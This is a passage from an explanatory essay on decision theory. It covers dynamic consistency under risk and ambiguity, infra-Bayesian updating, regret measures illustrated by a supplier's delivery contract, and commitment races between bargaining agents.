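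At the start, the worst half of cases are those in which the market is weak. In a weak market, waiting brings 50 on average and selling brings 40, so the supplier plans to wait. Once the supplier learns that the market is weak, the worst half of the remaining cases is the one where waiting brings 20, so the supplier sells instead.

Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, call measures of this kind essentially static, because they consider one random outcome and ignore how information arrives. A nested measure avoids the problem by building today's risk out of tomorrow's. If ρₛ(X) is the risk of the result X as judged at time s, and t is a later time, then

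ρₛ(X) = ρₛ(−ρₜ(X)).

The minus sign is there because higher is better for results but worse for risk. A supplier with a nested measure knows that in a weak market it will rate waiting at 20 and selling at 40, so it plans to sell. This plan is worse by 10 under the original measure. The nested measure also makes the supplier more cautious, since it judges the plan by the worst half of the worst half.

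Cohen and Elliott prove that an agent's best plans are time-consistent, whatever policies are available, if and only if its valuations meet this condition. If two policies agree up to some date, and the first is certain to look at least as good as the second on that date, then the first must also look at least as good now. The static measure violates this condition because selling looks better than waiting in a weak market and equally good in a strong one, but worse at the start.

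Even a nested measure can fail if the agent's horizon moves. Under the Basel II banking rules, regulators measure market risk over the next ten days and credit risk over the next year. These windows slide forward, so a decision made tomorrow covers a day that today's decision left out. Cohen and Elliott propose a weaker standard called dependability for such cases. The agent may change its plan only if the new plan would have looked at least as good at the start, had the agent been able to consider it then. This standard seems sensible for any agent that thinks of more options as it goes along.

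### An urn with an unknown mix

Caution about unknown probabilities can produce a similar reversal in a single draw. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent draws a ball without looking. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins. Otherwise, it learns only that the ball isn't yellow and must bet on red or black.

The agent has no basis for choosing one prior over the mix, so it keeps them all and rates each plan by its chance of winning under the least favourable one. (Minimising the largest possible regret is another cautious rule.) Let x be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − x. A plan to bet on black wins with probability

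x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3

whatever the mix. A plan to bet on red wins with probability

1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x,

which may be as low as 1/3. So the agent plans to bet on black.

Then it learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every prior separately by Bayes' rule. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + x), between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black becomes x/(1/3 + x), between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, red now wins one time in three and black never wins, so the agent switches to red. Bastianello and colleagues work through the same problem for a government choosing between two policies, with low, medium and high climate sensitivity in place of the colours.

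Black was a safe plan because any shortage of black balls meant more yellow ones. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it still guards against a shortage of black balls but no longer counts the extra yellow ones that would make up for it. Its probability for red, which was exactly 1/3 before the news, has also widened to a range. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, discuss this widening, known as dilation, and explain the reversal by imagining a bookie who picks the prior that is worst for the agent. A bookie who has to pick before the draw cannot hurt an agent that plans black. A bookie who picks after hearing "not yellow" can make a bet on black certain to lose by setting x to 0. The agent reverses its choice because it guards against the first bookie when it plans and the second when it bets.

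Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the right decision depends on which bookie the agent needs protection from. Nobody can change the balls in a real urn after the draw, which favours the plan.

### Enlarging the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider found in 2003 what it takes for a worst-case agent to be dynamically consistent while updating every prior separately: its set of priors must be rectangular. To check this, take the probabilities of the possible observations E₁, E₂, … from one prior P₀, and take the beliefs after each observation from other priors P₁, P₂, …, which may all be different. Together they make up a new prior

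Q = Σᵢ P₀(Eᵢ) · Pᵢ(· | Eᵢ).

The set is rectangular if it already contains every prior that one can assemble in this way.

The urn's set of priors isn't rectangular. Under one prior, the urn has no yellow balls, and under another it has no black ones, but no prior rules out both colors, because then all 90 balls would be red. A designer can repair the set by adding the missing combinations. In the enlarged set, the probability t that the ball isn't yellow and the probability p that such a ball is red can each take any value from 1/3 to 1 independently. A plan to bet on red then wins with probability 1 − t + tp, which is at least 1/3. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 1 − tp, which can be as low as 0. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and later does so.

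This removes the disagreement by changing the plan to match the behaviour. Both the original and the repaired agent end up betting on red, but the repaired agent plans to do so from the start, giving up a plan that would have won two times in three whatever the mix.

Bastianello and colleagues defend the enlargement by treating each prior as the opinion of an expert with a veto. The new priors are extra experts whose opinions combine those of the old ones. The enlarged panel is the largest that keeps the same range of beliefs after each observation without giving the observations any new probabilities. Relying on a single expert would also make the agent consistent, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective way to pick the best one.

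The extra experts put the probability of red anywhere from 1/9 to 1, though the agent can be certain that it is 1/3. Suppose the agent must choose in advance between a bet on red, which it knows has a 1/3 chance of winning, and a bet on black or yellow, which it knows has a 2/3 chance. If it is going to learn along the way whether the ball is yellow, the enlarged set gives the first bet a worst-case chance of 1/9 and the second a worst-case chance of 0. The agent therefore chooses the first bet, which is half as likely to win as the other. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as the effect of greater ambiguity. They also quote Ghirardato and two co-authors, who would demand dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. The second position is more plausible, because expecting to learn whether the ball is yellow is a poor reason to prefer the worse bet.

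Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will learn and in what order. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* describes it as a joint restriction on the priors and on how uncertainty unfolds. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) draws on work by Ellis to show that, where every signal is possible in every state, a set of priors can be rectangular for both of two natural orders of learning only if the agent began with a single prior. A designer who doesn't know the order in which facts will arrive therefore can't be sure they have enlarged the set of priors correctly.

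Nested valuations restrict the agent's attitudes as well as its beliefs. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that under a standard monotonicity assumption, such valuations imply constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, being better off in every state can't make the agent more willing to accept unknown probabilities.

### Carrying along the branch not taken

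Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, keeps the original priors and changes the update rule. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that updating each prior separately goes wrong because the best plan may hedge between several branches, and an agent that ends up in one branch then forgets the others. An infra-Bayesian agent attaches a constant to each prior to keep track of the value in the branches that didn't happen.

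Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule in a form that a computer can use. Each prior becomes a pair (m, c), where m assigns weights to histories and c is the constant, initially 0. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let g be the return from each history. The update is

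(m, c) → (m · L, c + m((1 − L) · g)).

The agent thus keeps the weights of the histories that are still possible and adds the expected return of the histories that have been ruled out to the constant. It then rescales all the pairs together so that a guaranteed return of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 is worth 1.

In the urn, learning "not yellow" leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and x on black. Yellow would have won with probability 2/3 − x, so that becomes the constant. A bet on black is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 under every prior, and a bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, which is 1/3 at worst. Rescaling changes nothing here. The agent started with these same values, so it bets on black as planned.

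| Rule | Plan | Bet after "not yellow" | Chance of winning that the bet guarantees at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update each prior separately | Black | Red | 1/3 |
| Enlarge the set until it is rectangular | Red | Red | 1/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Black | Black | 2/3 |

The drawback is that the agent's bet depends on things it knows didn't happen. Suppose yellow had meant losing instead of winning. The constant would then be 0, and the agent would plan to bet on red and then do so. After "not yellow", the two games offer the same choice with the same balls, but the agent bets on black in one and red in the other. Hanany and Klibanoff begin *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) with a pair of games like this. Their own rules also preserve the plan, and according to *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), the rules do this by letting the agent's preferences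 depend on its past choices and the options it had. Hill (2020) thinks the dilemma arises only because economists have formalised dynamic consistency badly, and that a better version is compatible with this kind of caution.

With a single prior and nobody predicting the agent, the constant doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of every option. But with many priors, the constant helps determine which prior is worst, so a world that the agent has ruled out can still influence what it does, much as Demski's lizards influence an updateless agent.

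Sticking to the plan does protect the agent from manipulation. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2021) describes a politician who wants a voter to choose the status quo over a new policy. The new policy is better in one of two equally likely states and worse in the other, and without further news the voter prefers the new policy. By committing to an ordinary policy experiment, the politician can get the voter to choose the status quo at most three-quarters of the time. The politician could instead promise a message that reveals the state, without specifying which message means which state. A voter who updates each prior separately then fears the worst after either message and always chooses the status quo.

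Cheng proves that if both sides judge by the worst case and the voter keeps to the plan that was best beforehand, the politician gains nothing from this vagueness. A rectangular set of priors wouldn't protect the voter. It would include a prior under which the new policy is certain to be wrong, so the voter would plan on the status quo from the start.

### Predictors, and a buyer who never signs

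Kosoy also claims that infra-Bayesianism provides the first fully formal version of updateless decision theory. The agent allows a predictor such as Omega to predict anything, without modeling it directly, but assumes that a false prediction would lead to infinite utility. Omega doesn't make mistakes, so the agent will never see this assumption refuted. Since the agent plans for the worst case, which can't include infinite utility, it acts as if every prediction were correct. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays in counterfactual mugging.

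This works only if what happens doesn't depend on the agent's choices in a situation of probability zero, a condition that Kosoy calls pseudocausality. The condition fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty, so the agent never faces the choice that would show the prediction was wrong.

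The supply contract fails the condition in the same way. A buyer who expects the supplier to default at 150 doesn't sign, so the buyer's prediction is never tested. In the worst case the buyer declines whatever the supplier would do, so the supplier gains nothing by being disposed to ship. If buyers occasionally signed by mistake, their predictions would sometimes be tested and the method would work again. A designer could also write the buyer's rule into the supplier's model, but then the supplier would not have learned it.

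### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues report the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. They tested it on Newcomb's problem and on bandits, which are repeated choices between arms that give random rewards. As a check, they gave the agent a single prior in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and its results exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

In another bandit, the chance of a reward could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At any step, its expected reward is at most 0.3 below that of the better arm, while an agent that always chose the first arm could be 0.5 below. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one corner of the allowed range, and the first arm is better at some corners.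 Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led a Bayesian agent to the second arm too. Their agent keeps choosing the second arm however often the first gives more reward. They consider this correct, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive.

In the test on Newcomb's problem, the open box held 1 and the closed box held either 10 or nothing. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. But its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

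In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. Risky worlds contained a trap: the arm with the higher chance of reward also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and guarded against the worse case, though it used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which. The table gives results for agents that always took the action they currently rated best. Regret is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

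| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. A Bayesian that explored by Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, had almost the same catastrophe rate with the wrong prior, 64.5%. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6. The better arm gives 0.4 more reward per pull, so the agent typically chose the worse arm 99 times.

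Aryal and colleagues also note that the agent handles only a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses, and that its regret keeps growing in proportion to time. A bigger gap for a designer who wants plans and later choices to agree is that all these problems are stateless, so no choice affects which situation the agent faces next. The experiments compare cautious agents with Bayesian ones, but no experiment gives an agent a multi-step plan that it might later want to abandon.

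## Whether an ex post loss shows that keeping the commitment was a mistake

A supplier that ships at a cost of 150 has a regret of 50 when regret is measured, as in those experiments, against the best policy for someone who knew the true world. But even a supplier with the right prior and the best available policy has about an 89% chance of losing 50 at least once in ten contracts, so one such loss can't show that the policy was bad. What we can conclude from the loss depends on what the supplier could have done instead of delivering, and on how the buyer would have responded.

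### Measures of loss and regret

The supplier earns u(π, b, s) from policy π when the buyer does b and the cost is s. The buyer's response to a supplier with policy π is B(π). The demanding buyer signs if π is to deliver in both cases and otherwise declines.

The simplest measure is the realised loss, which is how much more the supplier would have earned by dropping the commitment after the buyer had signed:

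u(drop, signed, s) − u(keep, signed, s).

This difference is 50 when the cost is 150 and −60 when the cost is 40. The interim expected loss is its average, given what the supplier has observed so far. After a warning from the market report, the expected loss from staying committed is about 16 compared with cancelling at once, and about 35 compared with waiting to learn the cost and defaulting only if it is 150.

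Ex ante regret compares whole policies before any observation:

max over π′ of E[u(π′, B(π′), s)] − E[u(π, B(π), s)].

Under the original prior, it is 0 for "always deliver" and 38 for "default if costly", which gets no contract.

Two further measures compare policies with hindsight about the cost. External regret is how much better some other policy would have done if everyone else had behaved exactly as they did:

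max over π′ of u(π′, B(π), s) − u(π, B(π), s).

Policy regret lets the others respond to the alternative:

max over π′ of u(π′, B(π′), s) − u(π, B(π), s).

| Policy and measure | Cost 40 | Cost 150 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver, external regret | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Default if costly, external regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always deliver, policy regret | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Default if costly, policy regret | 60 | 0 | 48 |

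The defaulting supplier has zero external regret. The buyer never signs, and without a signature every policy earns 0, so no alternative would have earned more. Only policy regret includes the 60 that the supplier could have earned at the low cost if the buyer had trusted it.

The policies' average regrets differ by 38, exactly the difference in their expected earnings, because regret measures every policy against the same benchmark. Halpern and Leung (2013) point out in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that, with a single prior, minimising expected regret always ranks acts the same way as maximising expected utility. The best policy still has an average regret of 10 because the benchmark is what someone who knew the cost in advance would earn.

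With the easygoing buyer, who signs regardless, external and policy regret are equal. Always delivering still has a regret of 50 at the high cost, but its ex ante regret is now 10, because delivering only when the cost is 40 would have earned 48 on average. The same loss of 50 here results from a bad policy.

Minimax regret needs no prior and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the supplier measures policy regret, the rule selects delivery, which has a largest regret of 50, compared with 60 for rejecting the contract. It would reject the contract if the high cost were above 160. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it would accept the contract even if the supplier were 90% sure of the high cost, when the promise has an expected value of −39.

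A supplier that judged each option only by its lowest payoff would never sign, because −50 is worse than the 0 it gets by not signing. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, objects that this kind of caution often amounts to advice to do nothing. In his example, an agent can take any share of a gamble that gains a or loses b, and minimax regret selects the share a/(a + b). Under this rule, a supplier that could promise part of an order would promise 6/11 of it, which limits its regret to about 27 whichever cost occurs.

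A designer can also measure regret only against policies that keep the commitment, as Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) do in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*. By that measure, the supplier has nothing to regret at 150.

### When others respond to the alternative

The distinction between external and policy regret matters more when an agent deals with the same parties repeatedly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss fₜ in round t depend on all the agent's actions up to then. If the agent plays x₁, …, x_T, its external regret against the best fixed action y is

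Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y),

and its policy regret is

Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

The external benchmark changes the agent's actions but keeps the others' responses to its real ones, a situation that couldn't occur. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can do well by this measure without learning to choose well. If it finds an action after which every option is equally bad, it can repeat that action and never do worse than the alternatives.

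No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof uses a game in which the first move fixes every later loss. If the agent opens with one particular action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. After the bad opening, external regret stays at 0 while policy regret rises by 1 each round. A market in which no buyer will sign with a supplier that has ever defaulted works the same way. Each year after its first default, the supplier has no external regret, but it misses a contract that would have been worth 38 on average.

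If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the agent can hold each action for longer than that and treat the average loss over the batch as one result. In a standard bandit problem with T rounds, its total policy regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Likewise, a supplier that wants to know whether reliability pays should keep delivering until buyers have had time to respond, rather than judge by one expensive delivery.

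Low external regret can even require high policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an agent whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. The best policy is to always repeat, which earns 1/2 a round. But external regret also rises by 1/2 a round under this policy, because switching in any single round would have earned 1. The agent can keep external regret low only by earning almost nothing. Switching resembles defaulting on one contract, because the agent gains once and then earns less afterwards.

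The same paper proves that the conflict disappears when both sides use stable learning algorithms, whose choices depend little on the other side's last few moves. This is reassuring about slow-moving markets, but it doesn't cover a buyer who drops a supplier as soon as it becomes unreliable.

Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players who use tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each per round, while two who always defect earn 0.2. Yet tit-for-tat's external regret grows with every round, because this measure assumes that the other player would have kept cooperating, in which case defecting would have earned more. Players who both minimise external regret end up defecting. The paper proposes a version of policy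 regret that also considers alternative strategies that change over time and respond to past play, and tit-for-tat does well by that measure. This approach also requires limits on memory, so that players behave similarly after similar histories.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) compares the agent with one that had committed to a fixed policy from the start and faced the response that policy would have induced. Arora gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but he assumes that the opponent's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy. A buyer who signs when delivery is certain but walks away at the slightest doubt violates that assumption.

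Policy regret is also harder to measure than external regret, because nobody observes how others would have responded to a policy that the agent didn't follow. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a key challenge and defines a regret that can be calculated without that information, by valuing each alternative action as if everyone then kept their current policies. But the buyer's current policy towards a defaulting supplier is not to sign, so this regret would again leave out the lost contracts. A supplier without contracts has to learn what it is missing in some other way, such as by watching a reliable competitor or asking the buyer for its terms.

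### Bad luck and a bad prior

So far, the comparisons have taken the supplier's prior as correct. Let q be the true chance of the high cost, so that always delivering is really worth V(q) = 60 − 110q. The supplier expected V(0.2) = 38. The difference between what it earned and what it expected then has two parts:

earnings − V(0.2) = [earnings − V(q)] + [V(q) − V(0.2)].

The first bracket is luck, which averages zero over many contracts. The second is the error in the prior.

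| True chance of the high cost | Cost of this part | Earnings minus 38 | Luck | Prior error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | −88 | −88 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 150 | −88 | −44 | −44 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 66 | −44 |

After one costly part, the supplier is 88 below its expectation whether or not its prior was right. The supplier can also profit from a delivery despite having made an error, as in the last row.

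A wrong prior doesn't always make the promise a mistake. If q were 0.4, the supplier would have overvalued the contract by 22, but the promise would still have been worth 16. The promise was a mistake only if q exceeded the break-even chance of 6/11. If q were 0.6, the promise would have been worth −6, so the mistake would have cost 6 per contract on average, far less than the 50 the supplier actually lost.

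A single costly part is three times as likely if q is 0.6 as if it is 0.2, so it favours the higher figure by 3 to 1. If six parts in ten are costly, the evidence favours 0.6 by

(0.6/0.2)⁶ × (0.4/0.8)⁴ = 729/16,

or about 46 to 1. If only two in ten are costly, it favours 0.2 by about 28 to 1. The cheap parts matter as much as the costly ones: a supplier that counted its six losses and ignored its four profitable deliveries would put the odds at 729 to 1.

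How much this should change the supplier's beliefs depends on how confident it was. If it began by thinking 0.2 four times as likely as 0.6, the odds after one costly part are still 4 to 3 in favour of 0.2. The chance that the next part will be costly is then about 0.37, and another contract is worth about 19. After six costly parts in ten, the chance is about 0.57, just past the break-even point, and another contract is worth about −2.

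Near the break-even point, a short record is weak evidence about whether the promise has positive value. Observing six costly parts in ten favours a probability of 0.6 over 0.5 by only 1.2 to 1, although the promise is worth −6 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.5. However, a wrong decision near the break-even point loses little.

An agent with no prior probabilities can still learn from past cases. In their 2013 paper, Halpern and Leung give each hypothesis a weight. After each observation, they multiply the weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescale all the weights so that the largest is 1. Without weights, a supplier that thought the chance of a high cost could be 0.2 or 0.6 would still consider both equally possible after any number of parts. The weights let it gradually settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth, provided that the chance of a high cost stays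 the same from part to part. Otherwise, past costs would be of little help in predicting the next one.

Their rule is to choose the act whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. If both hypotheses start with a weight of 1, signing has an expected policy regret of at most 30 and declining has one of at most 48, so the supplier signs. One costly part cuts the weight on the hypothesis that the chance of a costly part is 0.2 to a third. The largest weighted regret is still 30 for signing but is now 24 for declining, so the supplier turns down the next contract. A Bayesian that started with even odds would put the chance of another costly part at 0.5 and sign again, for an expected gain of 5. A cautious agent that has little idea what to expect can therefore change its choice after one loss, though the two rules come to agree as the record grows.

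All of this matters first for deciding whether to sign again at the same price. A record showing that the prior was wrong doesn't by itself justify defaulting on a contract the supplier has already signed.

### Why it is hard to plan by regret

An agent could try to avoid later complaints by choosing whatever it expects to regret least. But regret depends on which options are compared, and these change as the agent acts. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) illustrates this with a student who has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. The payoffs below fit the paper's conditions.

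| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The student decides to play and then study. On the second day, studying both days is no longer possible. If the student compares only the two remaining plans, the best result in a hard exam is now 4 instead of 9. The largest regret is then 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so the student plays again. The student changes plans without learning anything about the exam. If the student keeps the lost option in the comparison, the largest regrets are still 5 for studying and 7 for playing, and the student studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping every original option prevents reversals when the agent learns nothing.

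In Hayashi's example, an investor loses an option and receives new information. The best plan by minimax regret is to hold a stock at first, then sell if the price falls in the first period. The price falls. Relative to having sold at once, selling now means a loss of 7, while holding on will end in a gain of 4 or a loss of 16. If the investor forgets the earlier chance to sell, the largest possible regret is 9 for holding and 11 for selling, so the investor holds on. If that chance stays in the comparison, the largest regret is 16 for holding and still 11 for selling, so the investor sells as planned.

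New information can cause a reversal even when no option disappears. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, a yellow ball wins whether the agent bets on red or black. Planning to bet on black has an expected regret of 1/3, the chance of drawing red, while planning to bet on red has an expected regret of up to 2/3. An agent that minimises the largest expected regret therefore plans to bet on black. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each prior separately, the largest expected regret rises to 1 for black but stays at 2/3 for red, so it switches to red.

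Weighting each prior by its likelihood removes this particular reversal. "Not yellow" is less likely if the urn has few black balls, so the prior for such an urn loses weight, and the weighted regrets return to 1/3 for betting on black and up to 2/3 for betting on red. The agent therefore bets on black as planned. It would make the same bet if yellow meant losing, because it regrets only what a different bet could have changed. Under the worst-case payoff rule with the infra-Bayesian update, the agent's bet depended on what yellow paid.

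The weights don't always prevent reversals. To rule them out in general, Halpern and Leung need a condition on the agent's beliefs much like rectangularity, and the agent must compare its options with every option it has lost. Hayashi shows that if an agent considers only the options it still has, full dynamic consistency forces it to maximise expected utility after the first decision. It must also do so at the first decision if a stage without news could come next. Anticipated regret then makes no difference to its choices.

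Neither remedy helps the supplier. Once the buyer has signed, delivering only when the cost is 40 earns the supplier 60 at that cost and 0 at 150, with no regret in either case. The supplier will deliver at a cost of 150 only if it keeps comparing whole policies across both costs as if the buyer could still respond to them, which amounts to following the policy it chose at the start.

### What each view accepts as evidence

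Someone who thinks that an agent should act on its current beliefs will judge whether to ship by the interim expected loss. Once the supplier knows that the cost is 150, the expected loss equals the realised loss of 50, which they consider reason enough not to ship. That loss isn't evidence that signing was a mistake, because that depends on what the supplier believed at the time. They would judge the decision to sign by its ex ante regret. The policy regret of 60 at the low cost is what the supplier lost by being unable to commit, but they won't accept it as a criticism of any act the supplier could have performed.

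For a resolute or updateless supplier, the relevant measure is ex ante regret under the original prior, which stays at 0 however much this part or later ones cost. A record of costly parts can still affect future contracts, since a good policy may include a rule to stop signing after six costly parts in ten. Unlike other defenders of resolve, Gauthier in his later principle releases the supplier from the commitment when the policy regret is 50.

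If the prior may be revised, the supplier should recompute ex ante regret under the new prior. A record of six costly parts in ten can change the answer. The reason for release is then the expected loss of 6 per contract, not the 50 that the supplier would save by defaulting this time.

A designer who builds in minimax regret has accepted in advance a regret of up to 50 on each contract, so a loss of 50 is no evidence against the rule, though a long run of such losses may show that the designer should have used probabilities. A loss of 300 after an export ban, however, shows that the designer's list of possible costs was incomplete. If the list had included a cost of 400, the largest regret from promising delivery whatever the cost would have been 300, and an agent following the rule would have turned the contract down.

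## Whether early commitments help or harm agents that respond to one another

In the supply contract only the supplier commits, and its commitment benefits both sides. The buyer pays 100 for a part it values at 120, and the supplier expects to earn 38, so together they gain 58. But they also have to agree on the price. The part costs 62 to make on average, so any price between 62 and 120 is better for both than no deal. If the buyer is sure that the supplier will never accept less than 115, its best reply is to pay 115. Likewise, the supplier's best reply is to accept 70 if it is sure that the buyer will never pay more. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit to these limits, there is no contract and they lose the whole 58.

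In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on a better outcome and only need a way to reach it. The supplier and buyer are in this position, and they reach the better outcome when the supplier binds itself to deliver. Agents in a bargaining problem prefer different good outcomes. DiGiovanni sees no obvious guarantee that more capable agents will be better at solving bargaining problems, because other agents create these problems.

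### The race to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent threatens anyone who seems likely to give in, and it gives in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

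Which agent moves "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that works out by reasoning alone that its rival will stand firm has in effect moved second, even if the two have never met. An agent that thinks for longer is more likely to discover something that makes yielding its best reply. Kokotajlo concludes that such agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but that each has a reason to commit sooner than the others.

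Committing early can go wrong in a game of Chicken. When Alice played against a predictor, only one side could foresee the other's move, but here each agent hopes that the other will foresee its commitment and yield. Each agent's payoff is −10 if they crash, −1 if it yields, and 0 if it gets its way. Each agent thinks there is a 0.05 chance that the other has already committed. If neither has committed, they toss a coin to decide who yields, so each has an expected payoff of −0.5.

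| Choice | Rival has committed | Rival has not committed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to daring | −10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hold off and respond | −1 | −0.5 | −0.525 |
| Yield at once | −1 | −1 | −1 |

To each agent, committing looks best by 0.025, so both commit and each loses 10. If both had held off, each would have lost 0.5 on average, the same loss each expected from committing.

Both agents calculated correctly, but from wrong beliefs about each other. If each knew how the other reasoned, neither could keep believing that the other had a 0.05 chance of committing. The only chance that could be true of both is 1/19, or about 0.053, because committing and holding off are then equally good. They would crash about once in 361 meetings, and each would lose about 0.53 on average. The game is nearly harmless at that chance, but if both agents slightly underestimate how likely the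 other is to commit, they are certain to crash.

Agents that only want to protect themselves can end up fighting too. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution allows as bullying. The other applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 100 to divide and one can't use more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the agent that could use everything and 33 to the other. If each agent favours the rule that gives it more, they claim about 117 between them, and each sees the other as the bully.

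People can rarely bind themselves like this, but Kokotajlo points out that an AI could by altering its code. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he has himself wanted to commit too early. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

### Using information without being steered by it

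Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless agents, thinks commitment races come from a trade-off that every agent faces. An agent that dares only if its rival yields will never crash, but a rival that knows this will dare and make the agent yield. An agent that ignores its rival can't be steered this way, but it also can't react to avoid a crash. The trade-off arises even if the agent observes nothing, since it can learn about the rival just by thinking about the rival's incentives.

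Soto argues that letting the agent learn everything and then decide which facts to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on the facts, the rival can steer the agent through it. If it doesn't, the agent has decided from its prior, before it knew what the facts were worth. Therefore, no rule for when to let an action depend on a piece of information is independent of a prior.

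Agents with different priors will settle the trade-off differently. In the game above, an agent that puts the chance of a committed rival at 0.2 expects to lose 2 by committing and 0.6 by holding off, so it holds off. An agent that puts the chance at 0.05 commits. If the two meet, the first agent yields and loses 1. If two agents of the second kind meet, they crash. An agent has a trapped prior when its early beliefs keep it from using the evidence that would correct them. The second agent's prior is trapped because it leads the agent to commit before finding out whether its estimate is right.

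In 2024, Soto thought it unlikely that most superintelligences would easily avoid commitment races. He was responding to the common view that they would be clever enough to do so. He argues that some tasks get harder as the agents get more capable. Beating a human at Go is equally hard however strong the program is, but beating a copy of itself gets harder as the program improves. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, because smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more for themselves. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't show which ability grows faster. He also allows that most thinking may be safe in practice and that agents may be able to tell when it is.

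### Whether an updateless agent is safe from information

Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant of anything. If using a fact would let others exploit it, the agent can follow a policy of acting as though it hadn't learned the fact. He mentions an exception for cases where another agent punishes it just for learning something, even at the punisher's own expense.

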